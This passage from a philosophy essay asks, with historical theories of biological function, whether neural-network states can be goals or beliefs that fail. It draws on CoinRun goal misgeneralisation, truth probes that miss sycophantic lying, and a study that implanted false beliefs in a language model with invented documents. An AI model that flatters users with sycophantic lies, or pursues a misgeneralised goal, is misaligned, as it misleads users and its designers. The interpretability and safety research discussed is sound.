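Suppose the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level and reaches the right-hand end, steered by some state inside its network. By Butlin's conditions, this agent has a goal, because training made its moves more likely based on the rewards they later led to. The earlier states that set the standard for this one are also easy to identify, because the same weights produced them at the end of training and haven't changed since. The state therefore still counts as a goal, but what the goal is remains an open question.

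During training, the state moved the agent to the right, which took it to the end of the level, where it got the coin and earned the reward. All these effects help explain why training kept the state, so we need a theory of content, as well as the state's history, to determine which of them is the goal.

On a consumer-based theory, we ask what explains the state's past successes. The explanation must include the coin, since reaching the right-hand end without one would have earned no reward. This suggests that the goal is to get the coin, much as the frog's state means *food*. But Kingsbury's treatment of the desire for something sweet, which a sugar-free sweet can satisfy, suggests a different answer. The mechanisms that choose the agent's moves use its state to go right, and the coin may be like the sugar. In that case, reaching the right-hand end without the coin satisfies the goal but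 leaves one of its functions unperformed.

Neander's producer-based theory covers sensory states, so we have to extend it to goals. The natural extension is to ask what training shaped the state to respond to. The state responds to the way ahead on the right and hardly at all to the coin, so the goal is to reach the right-hand end.

| Way of judging | The goal | The agent passes the coin and reaches the end | Source of the verdict |
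|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | get the coin | failed pursuit of the coin | Langosco and colleagues, who call this the "intended objective" |
| Training history, consumer-based content | get the coin, unless the coin is like the sugar | failed pursuit of the coin | inference from Millikan's theory |
| Training history, producer-based content | reach the right-hand end | successful pursuit of the right-hand end | inference from Neander's theory |
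| Current causal role | move right | successful pursuit of the right-hand end | Langosco and colleagues, who call this the "behavioral objective" |

Here, "intended" refers to the reward the experimenters chose, even though they put the coin at the end to see whether the agent would learn the wrong goal.

The two verdicts of failure also lead to different diagnoses. On the consumer-based reading, the historically normal conditions included a coin at the right-hand end, so moving the coin makes a sound state misfunction, just as city lights disrupt the glow-worm's way of finding mates. But if the designers meant the agent to find coins anywhere, it was inadequate from the start, because it never had that ability.

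Different training would make the verdict clearer. If an agent learned to play on levels with coins in random places, and damage to the part that detects coins then made it run past them, both historical readings would count this as a failed pursuit of the coin, because training had favoured going to the coin even when it was not on the right. If the reward had instead been for reaching the right-hand end and the coin was only decoration, all four ways of judging would agree that an agent that ran past the coin had succeeded.

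The original experiment is hard to judge because its training never separated the coin from the right-hand end. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments raises the same difficulty without involving location. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Every rewarded object in its training had been both yellow and a line, so the history of rewards doesn't determine whether choosing the gem was a success or a mistake.

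### Reading a state and altering it

Researchers first have to find a state that might be a belief. They often use a probe, as in the Othello experiments. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose only two numbers matter. "Paris is in France" produces 3 and 1, and "Paris is in Spain" produces 1 and 1. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 scores the first sentence 3 and the second 1, so counting any score above 2 as true separates them.

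But the network may not use what a probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties that the networks could not use for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, says that a probe might, for example, pick up information "leftover" from earlier processing.

In the example, researchers could check this as they did with Othello, by giving the network the true sentence and lowering the first number from 3 to 1. If the network then answers that Paris is not in France, it was probably using that number.

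### Harding's requirement that a state can be wrong

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents some property of the input:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

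The third criterion exists because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she changes BERT's activity so that probes now classify "waltzes" as a noun, while altering other information as little as possible. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activity misrepresented the word.

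This test can show that a state is wrong, but not that any part of the network has malfunctioned. Harding allows that the earlier part of the network may have malfunctioned or may be working properly on unfamiliar kinds of input. In Sullivan-Bissett's terms, the second case is a misfunction. Harding notes that followers of Neander would usually deny that this second case is a misrepresentation.

The test also relies on the investigator to specify the task. A historical theorist would want training to determine the task, because otherwise what counts as an error depends on what the investigator chose to study. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise argues that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

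### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because any state that represents a claim as true or false could get it wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards instead. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
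- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning makes little difference to it.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model uses it, as one would use a belief, in determining what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was right more than 80 per cent of the time on sentences about common facts, none of which contained negations. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probe was not simply detecting whether a sentence was true.

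None of the four standards involves history. A single false state can still pass, because the standards apply to the representation as a whole, which may be mostly accurate. Lewis's population test similarly counts the madman's state as pain because of what such states do in other people. But if the representation becomes inaccurate on every subject, it fails the accuracy standard. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model's representations aren't worth calling beliefs if the model represents truth poorly and this doesn't affect its performance. On the historical test, they might still be beliefs, just as a heart that never beats can still be a heart.

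### What recent experiments found

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on these standards. On coherence, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models' answers to questions about their beliefs pass consistency checks more often. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for an exact form of coherence in what probes read from models' activity and reports little of it. It recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein do.

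Uniformity and use can conflict. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true or honest example above a false or dishonest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

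Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of example they were trained on, and they transferred well between the five types. But they scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They did equally badly when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on these last examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to get them backwards, as we would expect if it had partly learnt to label true statements as lies.

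Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the examples together, and it did well on every kind, so there was a general pattern, as uniformity requires. They then altered the model's activity to see which patterns it used. Strengthening the patterns specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but strengthening the general pattern made it slightly worse. The general pattern therefore best met the standard of uniformity but did badly on use.

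*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides other evidence of use. Researchers used 200 questions to find a pattern for correctness in six models, then altered it while the models answered 617 others. In every model, at least four percentage points of the effect were specific to that pattern. However, the scoring was crude because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the right answers than with the wrong ones.

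Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model false beliefs. They chose 24 false claims, some plausible and some absurd, and usually implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Their most successful method trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

One implanted claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim, such as writing a program for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue with it. Most of the implanted claims affected the model's work on related tasks and persisted through these challenges, and the model's internal activity for them resembled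 its activity for ordinary knowledge.

The results were worse for the absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse *cube* law used the law in physics problems but could identify that claim as false when asked to criticise a text. This state resembles the delusion of LU, who maintained that she was dead but accepted that dead people can't move or talk.

The more plausible implanted claims come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, even though they are false. But the model need not have malfunctioned. Its later training rewarded it for predicting documents that asserted the falsehood, and it learnt to do so. Its states have succeeded if their function is only to track what documents say. If their function is to track the truth, the model is like the reader of the misprinted encyclopedia, whose mechanisms were sound but received bad information.

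### What would show that a state is supposed to track the truth?

No experiment described so far shows that a state has the function of tracking the truth but fails to perform it. On the historical test, this would take evidence about training as well as about the present state. The theories suggest four things to look for:

1. At some stage of training, states of this lineage matched the truth.
2. Training kept them *because* they matched it, and not because they matched something that usually goes with it.
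3. The state no longer matches the truth, at least in some cases.
4. Later parts of the network still use the state, so that correcting it improves the output.

Harding's test for misrepresentation provides evidence for the last two. The first two concern the network's past, which is unusually easy to study. Developers can save copies of a network at intervals during training, and researchers can probe and alter each copy. They can also repeat the training with different data, which nobody can do with the evolution of the heart.

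The second is the hardest to establish, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent's goal was hard to identify. Suppose a model's training includes 1,000 questions, and the popular answer is true for 980 of them. A state that tracks popular opinion then produces 980 true answers, and one that tracks the truth produces 1,000. If the raters check the other 20 questions and reward the true answers, tracking the truth earns more reward, so training can favour it. If they share the popular mistakes, tracking opinion earns 1,000 rewards and tracking the truth only 980. The 20 questions play the same role as the 2 per cent of CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins.

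We can't tell whether a failed state is still a goal or a belief by looking only at the finished model. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the versions that existed before assistant training. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the earlier versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Assistant training had evidently changed how the models handled sycophantic lies. But we can't tell from the scores whether the states had acquired the function of tracking approval, because a state can change without acquiring a new function.

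### Damaged parts and parts that never learnt

Suppose a network has a component that marks statements as true or false, and training kept it because its marks were right. After the developers release the network, a fault changes some of the component's weights, and it now marks every statement as true. Like the heart that stopped after sixty years, the component once had the ability it was selected for. If enough of its structure remains, its marks are still supposed to track the truth, so the component is malfunctioning.

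Now suppose the fault occurs while someone is copying the sound network onto another computer. The component in the new copy has been defective from the start and has never marked anything correctly. But it descends from a component that did its job, and it has mostly the same structure. It meets both of Sullivan-Bissett's conditions, as the heart in Holt-Oram syndrome does, so it too is malfunctioning.

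A third network has the same design, but its training ended before the corresponding component learnt to distinguish true statements from false ones. This component also marks everything as true. It has no ancestors that tracked the truth, so training has not given it that function. Millikan's production clause gives it at most the function of lowering the loss, not that of tracking truth. If its designers meant it to track truth, it fails by their standard. But if they relied on training to shape what each part does, it hasn't failed at any particular job.

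| Component that marks everything as true | Did it ever track the truth? | Does it descend from one that did? | Verdict on the historical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged after training | yes | it is the same component | malfunctioning |
| Damaged in copying | no | yes | malfunctioning |
| Never learnt | no | no | no function of tracking truth from training |

All three verdicts are inferences from theories about organs and minds. The original CoinRun agent never learnt to find coins in the middle of a level, so in that respect it belongs with the third component.

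A researcher can also alter a network's activity for a moment without changing its weights. If she makes the network treat "Paris is in France" as false, its state misrepresents the facts, but the network will process the next sentence as usual. Her interference has made the component misfunction.

### The objection from prediction

The main objection to using history here is that people usually want to know what a network will do. Someone who knows that the CoinRun agent moves right can predict that it will run past the next coin, while someone who knows only that its goal is to get the coin might expect it to turn back. If we attribute beliefs and goals in order to predict behaviour, a state's current causal role seems to be a better guide than its history.

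Some of the research on language models takes this approach. Herrmann and Levinstein want their standards to pick out representations that are useful to people studying a model, partly because they help predict what the model will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something is enough to reconstruct its answers to a range of questions. The tasks include screening for kidney disease and playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the beliefs that models report with the decisions they make. Neither method requires knowing how the models acquired their states.

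The objection is strongest for two networks with identical weights and different pasts. If someone typed in random numbers that happened to match the trained CoinRun agent's weights, the result would be a network version of Swampman. It would play every level just as the trained agent does. Once we know a network's weights and inputs, knowing its history can't improve our predictions.

A historical theorist should accept this. In practice, though, nobody can predict everything a large network will do by inspecting its weights, so its training is useful evidence. Anyone who knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training could have foreseen trouble before the first test. But a causal-role functionalist can use the same evidence, just as a doctor may ask about a patient's past to find out what is wrong now without assuming that the illness consists in that past.

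The historical theorist's better reply is that we classify states to identify what has gone wrong, as well as to predict what they will do. We can say that the damaged component is *supposed* to track the truth without predicting that it will, just as we can say that a diseased heart is supposed to pump without expecting it to. The three components that mark everything as true may behave identically, but the first two have lost something that a sound copy could restore, whereas the third needs training it never had.

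The causal-role functionalist can still say that this is useful information about the components' pasts, not about what kind of state they now produce. Engineers could also judge all three components by whether they distinguish true statements from false ones, since that is what the engineers want. That standard may be enough for a part that somebody designed for a purpose. It is less helpful for a unit that nobody designed for a purpose, such as the one that produced Lucie's 13,483. If such a unit can fail, and not merely do something its owners dislike, the standard probably has to come from the effect that led training to keep it.
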